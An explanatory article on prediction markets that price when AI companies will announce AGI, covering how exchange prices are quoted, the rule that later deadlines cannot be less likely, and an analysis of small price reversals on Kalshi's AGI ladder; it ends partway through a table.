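# Inconsistent probabilities across deadlines in AI timeline markets

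## What AI timeline markets are and how their prices are quoted

An AI timeline market is a prediction market in which people stake money, or sometimes points, on when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The real-money contracts cover only whether a company will announce that it has built one. Exchanges often list the same question with successive deadlines, such as before 2029, before 2030 and before 2031, in a set called a deadline ladder. Anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030, so the probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later. Quoted prices sometimes do fall, however, and markets on closely related AGI questions can have very different prices. How much this matters depends on what the quoted numbers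 represent, and one contract can have several "prices" at the same moment.

### A contract that pays one dollar

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A No contract does the reverse. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, a help page from the largest US exchange of this kind, explains that the exchange pairs a person who wants Yes with a person who wants No, and the two put up $1 between them. If the Yes buyer pays 70 cents, the No buyer pays 30, and whoever is right collects the dollar. Buying No at 30 cents therefore amounts to selling Yes at 70, and a trader can do it without owning any Yes contracts.

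The price of a Yes contract looks like a probability because traders compare it with their own estimate of the event's chance. If a trader thinks the event has probability q and Yes costs p, the trader gains 1 − p with probability q and loses p with probability 1 − q. The expected gain is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. Traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies therefore have a reason to buy, those who think it less likely have a reason to sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. Kalshi tells readers to treat a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance, or odds of three to one against.

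That reading needs more assumptions than it seems to. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reviews the theory, including a model by the economist Charles Manski (2006) in which traders care only about expected gain and put all their wealth on the side they favor. Because each dollar buys more contracts on the cheaper side, the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only when the share of traders whose belief is above the price equals the price. A price of 30 cents therefore implies only that 30% of traders think Yes is worth more than 30 cents. If those traders' beliefs are barely above 30% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the average belief is 9%. If they are certain of Yes and everyone else is just below 30%, the average is 51%. For a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p². Later work found that the price equals the average belief under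 narrow conditions, in which traders size their bets by logarithmic utility and beliefs are spread symmetrically.

Reading prices as probabilities works fairly well in practice, at least near the end of a contract's life. Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied, except that long shots were persistently overpriced. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. But the sample covers only the last ten days before closing, and some AGI contracts have four years to run. For longer horizons, Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of InTrade, an earlier prediction market, where long shots were overpriced and favorites underpriced well before closing. A possible reason is that a dollar due years from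 now is worth less than a dollar today.

### One order book and its several prices

Kalshi and Polymarket, its main rival, do not set prices. Each keeps an order book, a public list of the offers that traders have posted and nobody has yet accepted. Kalshi uses the words "maker" for the trader who posts an offer and "taker" for the one who accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce a real book from 7 May 2025, for a contract that paid $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. Its best offers, with contract numbers worked out from the dollar amounts, were these:

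| Order | Price of Yes | Money available | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-best offer to sell | 33¢ | $3,336 | about 10,100 |
| Best offer to sell | 32¢ | $33.60 | 105 |
| Best offer to buy | 28¢ | $16.80 | 60 |

The ask, 32 cents, is the lowest price a seller will accept, and the bid, 28 cents, is the highest price a buyer will pay. The spread is the gap between them, 4 cents, and the midpoint is their average, 30 cents. The last price, 28 cents, is the price of the most recent trade. A bid of 28 cents for Yes is also an offer to sell No at 72 cents, so a person who bought both Yes and No at once would pay $1.04 for a guaranteed $1, before fees.

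Kalshi's website showed this contract at 28% because its headline figure was the last traded price. A buyer would have paid 32 cents each for the first 105 contracts and 33 cents after that. The last price here matched the current bid, but on a contract that seldom trades, it may be days old, and the bid and ask may have moved a long way since. Two neighboring deadlines on a ladder can then show last prices from different days, so comparing them mixes old opinion with new.

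Polymarket instead displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents appear as 37%. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade. The percentage is therefore a midpoint for a busy contract and a last trade price for a neglected one, though the two look alike on the screen. Traders also can't count on trading at the midpoint. On Polymarket's page *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion stood at 18%, with Yes offered at 21 cents and No at 85. An offer of No at 85 cents is equivalent to a bid of 15 cents for Yes, and 18 is halfway between 15 and 21.

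People often confuse volume with open interest. Volume counts all the trades ever made in a contract, while open interest counts only the contracts that people still hold. If Ann buys one Yes contract while Ben takes the No side, volume and open interest are both 1. When Ann sells her contract to Cara, volume rises to 2 and open interest stays at 1. If Cara and Ben then trade with each other to close their positions, volume reaches 3 and open interest drops to zero. A contract can therefore have high volume even when traders have almost no money at stake in it. Kalshi's data feed lists the two figures separately, along with the last price and the volume of the past 24 hours.

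### Where people trade, and where they only forecast

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, licensed Kalshi in November 2020. Earlier American markets such as PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets had to limit how much each person could stake, but Kalshi's license has no such limit. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, puts Kalshi's trading at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays, which are bets on several outcomes at once. Polymarket, which also uses real money, matches orders on its own servers and settles trades on a blockchain.

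Manifold looks similar but uses a play-money currency called mana. Traders can bet even when no other trader wants the opposite side, because the site uses an automated market maker, which holds a pool of Yes and No shares and sets the price with a formula based on the pool's contents. In the simplest formula of this type, the number of Yes shares multiplied by the number of No shares stays constant. For example, a pool with 100 of each gives a price of 50%. A bet of 10 mana on Yes adds 10 shares to each side, and the bettor then takes out Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. The bettor gets about 19 shares, and the price rises to about 55%. Such a market always has a current price, but a modest bet can move it considerably when the pool is small.

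Nobody trades on Metaculus. Members submit forecasts, which the site combines into a community figure, and earn a score for accuracy. Inconsistent forecasts can persist there without anyone losing money because the site offers no opportunity for arbitrage, which means buying one thing and selling a related one at prices that guarantee a profit. On Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, a trader who sees an earlier deadline priced above a later one can try to sell the first and buy the second, which pushes the two prices back into order. Traders on Manifold earn their profit in mana.

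### The AGI contracts

Kalshi's broadest AGI ladder covers whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. When listed in 2026, it had thirteen deadlines, from 1 July 2026 to 1 January 2031. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries the contracts, reproduces the rule on its page *When will any company achieve AGI?* The company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, but the rule includes no test of the system itself. The terms "AGI-like," "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count.

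The second Kalshi ladder concerns OpenAI alone. The CFTC's register, *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists it under 5 January 2024 with an accurate title, "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows three deadlines, before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030, and says the contract pays if OpenAI announces it has attained AGI. The wallet's heading omits the word "claim," which makes the contract look like a bet on whether OpenAI achieves AGI.

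Polymarket has one contract on the same company, with a single deadline and so no ladder. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a tracker page that copies exchange data, reports that the contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created an AGI. Total trading had reached $78,330 by 3 June 2026, well above the $8,982 staked on the median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' sample but far below Kalshi's quarterly total.

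All the real-money contracts, then, pay on an announcement. Yes holders would be paid in full if a company claimed AGI for publicity, even if few experts would call the system AGI, and would get nothing if a company built AGI and kept quiet. The prices are therefore forecasts of what firms will say in public, which the people who decide what a firm says may know beforehand. Kalshi's terms for the any-company ladder bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. Insider betting is a concern outside AGI markets too, and The Information, a technology news outlet, has described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential company plans.

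Manifold's series "Will we get AGI before..." is more directly about AGI itself. *Will we get AGI before 2027?* links to markets for 24 yearly deadlines, from before 2025 to before 2048. Each resolves Yes if a system with humanlike general abilities "is created and publicly announced" in time. Somebody has to judge whether a system qualifies, and since November 2025 the site's moderators have tied resolution to another Manifold market, on the specific year in which AGI arrives. One trader in the comments attributed a fall in the price to this change of judge, expecting moderators to be more conservative than the market's absent creator.

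The quotes below come from copies of the exchanges' data, except Manifold's, which comes from a copy of its own page. Solflare and another tracker, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), give percentages without bids and asks.

| Contract | Yes price by deadline | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | before 2029: 56%; before 2030: 57%; before 2031: 62% | PredictMarketCap, 28 March 2026 |
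| Kalshi, any company | before 2029: 64%; before 2030: 71%; before 2031: 73% | Solflare, undated |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | before 2027: 15%; before 2028: 26%; before 2030: 44% | Solflare, undated |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | before 2027: 12% | ClearMarket, 3 June 2026 |
| Manifold, AGI | before 2027: 3% | Manifold, after 8 February 2026 |

In every row with several deadlines, the price rises as the deadline gets later, as it should. But the March list also had two deadlines in 2028, and the price for April was higher than the price for July.

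Some of these contracts have expired. Polymarket's earlier version, with the same wording and a deadline of 31 December 2025, drew about $358,000 of trading. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows late sales of Yes at a tenth of a cent, which means traders saw almost no chance of a Yes. Manifold's markets for 2025 and 2026 are also past their dates. The first deadline on Kalshi's any-company ladder passed on 1 July 2026. A qualifying announcement before that day would have settled all thirteen contracts as Yes, because it would have met every later deadline too. Three contracts run until the end of December 2026: the first step of Kalshi's OpenAI ladder, Polymarket's OpenAI contract and Manifold's "before 2027". If OpenAI makes no announcement by then, Kalshi's OpenAI ladder will have two deadlines left, before 2028 and before 2030.

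## The rules that prices for successive deadlines must obey

Prices on a deadline ladder should never fall as the dates get later, whether the subject is AI or anything else. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied Polymarket's ladders on wars and diplomacy, including one on whether the US would strike Iran by each of 63 dates in 2026. On 21 February, a week before the strike, Yes cost 20 cents for 28 February, 63 cents for 31 March and 75 cents for 31 December.

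### Monotonicity, containment and the sum rule

Take two dates, the second later than the first. The event can happen by date 2 in only two ways: it happens by date 1, or it happens after date 1 but no later than date 2. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(by date 2) = P(by date 1) + P(after date 1 and by date 2)

The last term is a probability and cannot be negative, so P(by date 2) must be at least as large as P(by date 1). This rule is called monotonicity. The gap between two prices is the probability traders assign to the event happening between the two dates. In the Iran ladder, traders put 43% on a strike in March (63 − 20), 12% on one later in the year and 25% on none by the end of December.

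The proof assumes that both contracts have the same criteria and start counting at the same moment. Kalshi's any-company ladder, in the wording that PredictMarketCap reproduces, covers only announcements made after "issuance", when the exchange lists the contract. Suppose a company makes an ambiguous claim in May, and the exchange adds a later deadline in June while the claim is still disputed. If the exchange then accepts the claim, the older contract pays and the new one does not, so the earlier deadline could rightly cost more during the dispute. Otherwise the exception hardly matters, because an undisputed announcement in May would have settled the older contract before the new one existed.

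Containment has the same proof. If event A cannot happen without event B, then A cannot be more probable than B, because P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A). Monotonicity is the special case in which A and B differ only in their dates. Containment also applies to Kalshi's two AGI ladders, because an announcement by OpenAI is an announcement by some company. As long as the two resolution rules accept the same statements, the OpenAI contract should never cost more than the any-company contract with the same deadline. Solflare's undated quotes for "before 2030" satisfy this, at 44% for OpenAI and 71% for any company. Together, the two rules imply that an announcement by OpenAI before 2028 cannot be more probable than one by some company before 2029.

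Kalshi relies on containment in its own bookkeeping. Its help page *Collateral Return* uses the example of how many people check in with the TSA, the US airport security agency, on a given day. If more than 3 million people check in, more than 1 million did. A trader buys Yes on "above 1,000,000" for 80 cents and No on "above 3,000,000" for 70 cents, a total of $1.50. At least one of the two must pay $1, so the trader can lose at most 50 cents, and Kalshi ties up only that much if the trader has switched the feature on. The matching pair on a deadline ladder is Yes on the later date and No on the earlier one. If that pair cost less than $1, buying it would guarantee a profit, and this is the trade that exploits a reversal.

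The sum rule concerns a single date, T. The outcomes "by T" and "after T or never" cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

A reader can easily misapply this rule to Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a market on a benchmark that compares how efficiently AI systems and people get through the levels of game-like environments. In a copy from 17 June 2026, the prices were 15% for before July 2026, 52% for before January 2027, 81% for before July 2027, 87% for before January 2028, 88% for before July 2028 and 91% for before January 2029. These six prices are in order. A seventh answer, "Any time after January 1 2029", stood at 7%. Adding that to the 91% gives 98%, so the market looks two points short of 100%.

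But the seventh answer pays only if a model reaches 50% some day, so it leaves out "never". For these two answers the rule requires only that the sum not exceed 100%, and 98% passes. The missing two points may be the chance traders gave to no model ever reaching 50%. Rounding cannot explain all of the gap, because two figures rounded to whole percentages and adding up to 98 have a true total between 97 and 99. Nobody would bother to close the gap anyway, because "never" has no date on which anyone can confirm it, so a trader who bet on it could wait indefinitely to collect.

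In April, the market's creator switched to a newer, slightly more generous version of the benchmark's scoring, which annoyed at least one commenter. Such a change can move every price on a ladder, but it doesn't affect the order the prices should follow, because a single published score decides all the answers.

Another Manifold market did break the sum rule. In *When will Epoch's Frontier Math be solved?*, traders bet on the year in which a score above 90% will first appear on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In a copy from 2025, the answers stood at 3% for 2025, 12% for 2026, 18% for 2027, 12% for 2028 and 30% for "Later/Never". Exactly one of these answers must be right, yet they add up to 75%. The market had 11 traders. One commenter complained that Manifold had started each answer at 50%, when five exclusive answers should have started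 at 20% each.

The site's software allowed this because Manifold, according to its FAQ, lets a question's creator choose whether the answers must add up to 100% or can move independently. Several answers to a question with successive deadlines can be right at once, so it has to use the independent setting, and then only trading keeps the probabilities in order. A user who wanted a proper format for date questions pointed out on Manifold that, with too few bets, "Before 2026" could have a higher probability than "Before 2027".

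### Why a reversal is an inconsistency in prices

A reversal might seem to show only that traders are confused about AI. It shows something narrower and more certain, which is visible in what two contracts on the same ladder pay:

| When a company first announces AGI | "Before 2029" pays | "Before 2031" pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | $1 | $1 |
| In 2029 or 2030 | $0 | $1 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 |

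The "before 2029" contract never pays out more than the "before 2031" contract. A trader who is certain that the announcement will come in 2028 or not at all should value the two equally, and under any other belief the later contract is worth at least as much. No belief about AI therefore justifies paying more for the earlier contract.

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) give the general form of this argument in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*. They call a set of prices coherent if it is a weighted average of the contracts' payoffs in each possible outcome, where the weights are probabilities that add up to one. With two deadlines, the payoffs are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), as in the table. If the weights are a, b and c, the earlier contract must cost a and the later one a + b, so the earlier contract can't cost more than the later one. Conversely, any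 two prices between 0 and 1 that meet this condition are coherent, with a equal to the earlier price and b equal to the difference. Monotonicity is therefore the only logical constraint on a ladder of prices between 0 and 1. A ladder with thirteen deadlines has fourteen possible outcomes, and a reader can check it by comparing twelve pairs of neighboring prices. Kroer and colleagues tested their method on bets about a basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible outcomes, where finding the incoherent prices takes heavy computation.

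They also prove that whenever prices are incoherent, some trade guarantees a profit. Their proof is for an automated market maker, which Manifold uses. On Kalshi and Polymarket, there may be nobody willing to trade at the displayed prices, so a reversal in those prices is still an inconsistency but does not always offer a guaranteed profit.

The rule holds even in Manski's model, where the price can lie far from the average belief. If the same traders are active in both contracts, and each thinks the event is at least as likely by the later date as by the earlier one, then at any price at least as many of them want to buy the later contract as the earlier one. The later contract's price therefore cannot be lower. Even if each trader's beliefs are consistent, the later contract can still trade below the earlier one when different people trade the two contracts, or when the same people trade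 them at different times.

### Does slow payment excuse a reversal?

A dollar paid in 2031 is worth less today than a dollar paid in 2029. If contracts paid only at their deadlines, buyers might reasonably offer less for a later deadline than for an earlier one because they would wait longer for the money.

This objection fails if both contracts settle when the event happens. Suppose a company announces AGI in May 2028. The "before 2029" and "before 2031" contracts then both pay their dollar that month. Whenever the earlier contract pays, the later one pays at the same time, and the later one also pays if the event happens between the two deadlines. The later contract is therefore worth at least as much as the earlier one at any interest rate.

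Holders of No bear the cost of waiting, because only the passing of the deadline can prove that nothing happened. Take a trader who could earn 3.5% a year elsewhere and who thinks, in December 2026, that an announcement has a 40% chance of coming before 2029 and no chance of coming in the two years after that. Ignoring the wait, No is worth 60 cents on either contract. With two years to wait, it is worth about 56 cents, and with four years about 52. Selling Yes amounts to buying No, so this trader would ask at least 44 cents for Yes on the earlier deadline and about 48 on the later one. The cost of waiting therefore raises the price of Yes on later deadlines, which makes a reversal harder to justify.

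All this depends on the exchanges' settlement rules. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* gives the full terms for contracts on whether a named AI company will release a named model before a date. These contracts expire by that date at the latest, but they expire early if the release happens, and payment follows no later than the next day unless the exchange is reviewing the outcome. Kalshi uses the same clause in at least one other contract on AI. The AGI ladders have the same "before a date" form, so they very probably settle the same way, but the exchange tells traders to check. According to Kalshi's *Timeline and Payout*, some markets close when the outcome occurs and others close at a listed date and time. Traders can easily check this in the exchange's data feed, where, according to Kalshi's *Market Lifecycle*, a field called "can_close_early" must be true before the exchange can make a market's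 closing time earlier.

Delays are possible even then. Most Kalshi markets settle within about three hours of a known outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, but the rules of some set a later time for deciding the result. In 2024, Kalshi also gave itself the power to postpone a contract's expiration when it cannot yet measure the outcome, for example while it waits for data. On an AGI ladder, such a delay would normally affect every open deadline, because one announcement decides them all.

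Once an outcome is known on Polymarket, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or premature. If nobody objects within two hours, the market pays. A dispute can extend this to between four and six days. Each deadline on a Polymarket ladder is a separate market, so one contract could pay several days before the contract for an adjacent deadline. At an interest rate of 3.5% a year, a six-day delay costs less than a tenth of a cent per dollar.

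If some ladder did pay only at its deadlines, monotonicity would still hold for the probabilities, but a later contract could be priced slightly below an earlier one. Each price would be the probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. With an interest rate r and t years between two deadlines, the earlier price could exceed the later one by a factor of up to (1 + r)^t without any inconsistency. At 3.5% and a gap of one year, a contract at 57 cents could have a later neighbor at about 55. With a gap of three months, the difference could be less than half a cent. In PredictMarketCap's list of 28 March 2026, the any-company contract stood at 51 cents for April 2028 and 48 for July 2028. For waiting alone to explain that difference, the interest rate would have to be about 27% a year, even if traders saw no chance of an announcement between the two dates.

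Even that small allowance mostly disappears on Kalshi. In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on cash and the value of open positions to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Once an announcement had made a payout certain, the contract would trade close to a dollar until its deadline and earn interest on nearly all of that, so a holder whose best alternative also pays 3.5% would lose almost nothing by waiting. The objection would be stronger on Polymarket, which in March 2026 paid 4% a year on positions in only thirteen events. Most were about elections or whether a national leader would stay in office, and none were about AI.

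### Prices that obey the rules but look odd

A ladder can be in perfect order and still describe a strange future. The useful measure here is the hazard, the probability that an event happens in a period given that it has not happened before. If p₁ is the price at the start of the period and p₂ the price at the end, then

hazard = (p₂ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The numerator is the probability that the event falls within the period, and the denominator is the probability that it is still to come when the period starts. For the raw April and July 2028 prices of 51 and 48 cents, the formula gives (48 − 51) / 49, or about minus 6%. A probability can't be negative, so a reversal is a hard violation. Any hazard from zero to 100% is allowed, because some consistent belief would produce it.

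Isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of prices in the right order, replaces the reversed pair with its average, 49.5 cents for both dates. With that repair, the March ladder gives these hazards:

| Period | Price at start | Price at end | Hazard in the period | As a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2026 to July 2028 | 0¢ | 49.5¢ | 49.5% | 26% |
| July 2028 to January 2029 | 49.5¢ | 56¢ | 13% | 24% |
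| 2029 | 56¢ | 57¢ | 2% | 2% |
| 2030 | 57¢ | 62¢ | 12% | 12% |

If the prices are taken literally, traders thought a company would quite likely announce AGI in the second half of 2028, would almost certainly not do so in 2029, and might well do so in 2030. To estimate probabilities between deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that an event that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen on each day between one deadline and the next. On that assumption, the daily probability falls to a twelfth of its previous level on 1 January 2029 and rises more than fivefold a year later.

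An uneven hazard can be sensible. If an event has a scheduled date, nearly all of its hazard should fall on that date. Fan and colleagues found that one day ahead, Polymarket prices pointed to the correct outcome on all 51 of the pre-scheduled central-bank rate decisions they examined. The hazard can also fall quickly when a crisis must either escalate or fade. The Iran ladder of 21 February implies a hazard of about 3% a day for the following week, about 2.5% a day in March and 0.14% a day for the rest of the year.

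Disagreement among forecasters also produces a falling hazard. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is on a fast track, with a 50% hazard every year, or a slow one, with a 5% hazard. The overall hazard is 27.5% in the first year. If nothing happens, the fast track looks less likely, so the hazard drops to about 21% in the second year and 15% in the third. Such mixed beliefs could explain why the hazard on the AGI ladder is lower in 2030 than in 2028.

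They cannot explain why it nearly vanishes in 2029 and then comes back. That pattern needs a reason why an announcement is unlikely in 2029 in particular. There could be one, because the contracts pay on an announcement and a company chooses when to make it. Traders might expect a company to wait for a product launch or a date in one of its business agreements. But someone would have to name the launch or agreement, and a reason that applied to a single firm would not be enough because the ladder covers every company in the world.

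A small error in one price is a simpler explanation. If "before 2030" had stood at 59 cents instead of 57, the hazard would have been 7% in both 2029 and 2030, which would not have looked unusual. Two cents is half the spread in the inflation contract that Bürgi and colleagues reproduced. The formula also magnifies errors. With 44 cents of probability left at the start of 2029, each cent of error in the "before 2030" price moves the 2029 hazard by more than two percentage points.

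Manifold's ARC-AGI-3 ladder has a similar dip. Over the five half-years from July 2026 to the end of 2028, its hazards are 44%, 60%, 32%, 8% and 25%. The 8% is for the first half of 2028, and nothing about the benchmark suggests that progress would stall then. Raising the mid-2028 price from 88% to 89% would change the last two hazards to 15% and 18%.

A constant hazard is the usual starting point for contracts of this type, and *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) uses it as the baseline for each category of event. Fan and colleagues tested how much information the shape of a ladder adds by comparing prices on 282 ladders about geopolitical conflicts with a forecast that kept each ladder's final price but assumed a constant daily hazard. The prices held only 0.04 bits of extra information about when an event would happen, compared with 0.25 bits about whether it would (one bit is the information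 in a fair coin flip). The margin of error on the timing gain included zero, and almost all of that gain came from ladders whose final price was at least 50 cents, as it is on the AGI ladder.

Traders can badly misjudge the date of an event even when the event is likely. In mid-January the contract for an Iran strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, and it paid nothing. The contract for 28 February had fallen to 7 cents one day before a strike made it pay out. These conflict ladders have deadlines days or months away, whereas AGI ladders run for years and have far fewer trades to correct their prices. The 62% total on the March ladder therefore deserves more weight than the way its prices divide that total among 2028, 2029 and 2030.

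## Reversed prices in Kalshi's AGI announcement contracts

Copies of Kalshi's any-company ladder from spring 2026 show seven reversals, none larger than four cents. In this table, "April 2028" means before 1 April 2028, and so on:

| Date in 2026 | Earlier deadline | Later deadline | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March | April 2028: 51¢ | July 2028: 48¢ | 3¢ |
| About 8 April | July 2027: 41¢ | October 2027: 40¢ | 1¢ |
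| About 8 April | January 2028: 50¢ | April 2028: 46¢ | 4¢ |
| About 8 April | January 2029: 59¢ | January 2030: 58¢ | 1¢ |
| 21 April | July 2027: 39¢ | October 2027: 38¢ | 1¢ |
| 21 April | January 2029: 62¢ | January 2030: 58¢ | 4¢ |
| 8 June | January 2030: 72¢ | January 2031: 69¢ | 3¢ |

The March prices come from PredictMarketCap. The prices from about 8 April come from Octagon AI, a site that compares Kalshi's prices with forecasts from its own model. Its page is undated, but the latest price move it lists was on 8 April.

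Four snapshots in ten weeks are too few to show how long a reversal lasted, and they would probably miss one that traders removed within minutes. None is from the second half of 2026, and by December the ladder's July and October 2026 deadlines had passed, leaving at most eleven of the original thirteen.

The contracts cover the same question, so the reversals are real and don't come from differences in wording. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers the April 2028 contract to its own customers, and the resolution criteria it publishes match those that Solflare gives for January 2031 word for word, apart from the date. Coinbase also states that the contract closes and expires as soon as there is an outcome, and otherwise on 1 April 2028 at 3:59 a.m. GMT, a minute before midnight in New York. Slow payment therefore can't explain the reversals.

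### The whole ladder in early April

Octagon AI gives three numbers for each of the thirteen deadlines: a Yes price, a No price and the last trade. The Yes and No prices add up to between $1.01 and $1.07 in every row, as asks should, and subtracting the No price from a dollar gives the bid for Yes:

| Deadline | Last price | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 17¢ | 11¢ | 16¢ | 13.5¢ |
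| October 2026 | 19¢ | 16¢ | 19¢ | 17.5¢ |
| January 2027 | 28¢ | 23¢ | 28¢ | 25.5¢ |
| April 2027 | 31¢ | 30¢ | 31¢ | 30.5¢ |
| July 2027 | 41¢ | 39¢ | 40¢ | 39.5¢ |
| October 2027 | 40¢ | 40¢ | 41¢ | 40.5¢ |
| January 2028 | 50¢ | 42¢ | 49¢ | 45.5¢ |
| April 2028 | 46¢ | 46¢ | 52¢ | 49¢ |
| July 2028 | 52¢ | 49¢ | 54¢ | 51.5¢ |
| October 2028 | 56¢ | 50¢ | 56¢ | 53¢ |
| January 2029 | 59¢ | 59¢ | 63¢ | 61¢ |
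| January 2030 | 58¢ | 61¢ | 62¢ | 61.5¢ |
| January 2031 | 61¢ | 59¢ | 64¢ | 61.5¢ |

At a single point in time, the last prices for these contracts contain three reversals, while the asks and bids contain one each. The ask falls from 63 cents for the January 2029 deadline to 62 cents for January 2030, and the bid falls from 61 cents for January 2030 to 59 cents for January 2031. The midpoints contain no reversals, although the final two are equal.

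No trader could have made a guaranteed profit from the reversals at the quoted prices. That would have required selling the earlier deadline's contract at its bid and buying the later one at a lower ask. The thirteen deadlines form 78 pairs, including those that aren't neighbors, and in every pair the later contract's ask was higher than the earlier contract's bid. The gap was smallest for July and October 2027, with a bid of 39 cents for July and an ask of 41 cents for October. A trader who bought No on July and Yes on October would have paid $1.02, before fees, for a guaranteed payout of at least $1.

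This test also shows whether the quotes are compatible with consistent beliefs. If the bid on the earlier contract is no higher than the ask on the later one, some pair of correctly ordered probabilities fits inside the two spreads. For example, someone who thinks an announcement has a 39.5% chance before July 2027 and a 40.5% chance before October 2027 would have no reason to accept any offer in either contract. Correctly ordered probabilities also fit the whole ladder, and the midpoints are one such set. When a reversal is executable, no such set exists.

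### How a last price creates a reversal

Trades normally happen at the bid when a seller accepts a waiting offer and at the ask when a buyer does. Suppose two neighboring contracts have the same spread, s, and the later contract's midpoint is higher by d. If the earlier contract last traded at its ask and the later one at its bid, the later contract's last price minus the earlier one's is d − s. If s is greater than d, this difference is negative and the prices appear reversed, even though nobody has changed their mind about AGI.

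In early April, the average bid-ask spread was 3.8 cents, and the midpoints of contracts with neighboring deadlines differed by an average of 4 cents. Whether a contract's last trade was a purchase or a sale could therefore change its last price by about as much as moving to the next deadline. In five of the twelve neighboring pairs, the earlier contract's ask was above the later one's bid. If each last trade were equally likely to have been a purchase or a sale, a quarter of those five pairs, or about one, would look reversed on a typical day, compared with the three that Octagon AI recorded.

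Four of the thirteen last-traded prices were outdated, falling outside the current bid and ask, and each reversal involved one of them. The January 2030 contract, for example, had last traded at 58 cents, but someone was now offering 61 cents for it. Replacing each outdated price with the nearest current quote removes two of the reversals. July and October 2027 become equal at 40 cents, and January 2029 and January 2030 become 59 and 61. Only January and April 2028 remain in the wrong order, at 49 (the ask) and 46 (the bid).

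The last price can also jump sharply without news. According to Octagon AI, the July 2026 contract rose from 5 to 14 cents on 28 March, fell from 16 to 7 on 1 April, fell from 14 to 6 on 5 April and was back at 14 the next day. Octagon AI found no event to explain any of these moves and noted that the contract did not trade on many days. Trades that alternate between a low bid and a high ask would produce the same pattern. On 8 April, the April 2027 contract rose from 22 to 31 cents. If the January 2027 contract was already at 28 cents, its last price in the table, it had been priced six cents above the April contract until that rise, a larger reversal than any of the seven on record.

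The March reversal has no recorded bid or ask, so it is not certain whether a trader could have profited from it. Less than two weeks later, the April 2028 contract had a bid of 46 cents and an ask of 52, while the July 2028 contract had a bid of 49 and an ask of 54. The March prices, 51 for April and 48 for July, are close to the later April ask and July bid. If the March quotes were similar, the reversal was probably another effect of the bid-ask spread.

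### A reversal that survives at the midpoint

The January 2029 and January 2030 contracts look worse on 21 April than in early April, and here the last price is not to blame:

| 21 April 2026 | Displayed price | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 62¢ | 56¢ | 65¢ | 60.5¢ |
| January 2030 | 58¢ | 54¢ | 62¢ | 58¢ |

The prices in every column are in the wrong order. Even when old trades are excluded, the midpoint of current offers is 2.5 cents higher for an announcement before 2029 than for one before 2030, which implies that the earlier deadline is more likely to be met. This is the best evidence of a real inconsistency in the AGI ladder.

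Yet traders could not have locked in a profit from the reversal. Selling the earlier contract would have brought in 56 cents and buying the later one would have cost 62, a net cost of six cents before fees. The spreads were nine and eight cents, compared with four cents and one cent about two weeks earlier. A trader who thought both contracts were worth 59 cents could have noticed that the midpoints were in the wrong order and still had no reason to buy the later contract at 62 or sell the earlier one at 56.

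The trader could instead have posted a higher bid, such as 57 cents for the January 2030 contract, and waited for a seller. That would have raised the midpoint to 59.5 cents and reduced the reversal to one cent. Nobody had done this at the time of the snapshot, which may mean only that few people were watching.

The displayed price for January 2030 may also have been out of date. It was 58 cents both in early April and on 21 April. The contract may have gone untraded for about two weeks, or its price may have moved and then returned to 58 cents.

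In early April, the last prices of the July and October 2027 contracts were 41 and 40 cents. The reversal was not executable then, because the quotes were in order, with a bid of 39 and an ask of 40 cents for July and a bid of 40 and an ask of 41 for October. On 21 April the displayed prices were 39 and 38 cents. Since both prices had changed, both contracts had probably traded in the meantime, and the one-cent reversal remained. No bid or ask is recorded for this pair on 21 April, so it is unknown whether the reversal was executable that day.

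### Three versions of the same day

On 8 June, the reversal was between the last two deadlines on the ladder. It disappears at the midpoint:

| 8 June 2026 | Displayed price | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Solflare's display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 72¢ | 68¢ | 72¢ | 70¢ | 71¢ |
| January 2031 | 69¢ | 69¢ | 73¢ | 71¢ | 73¢ |

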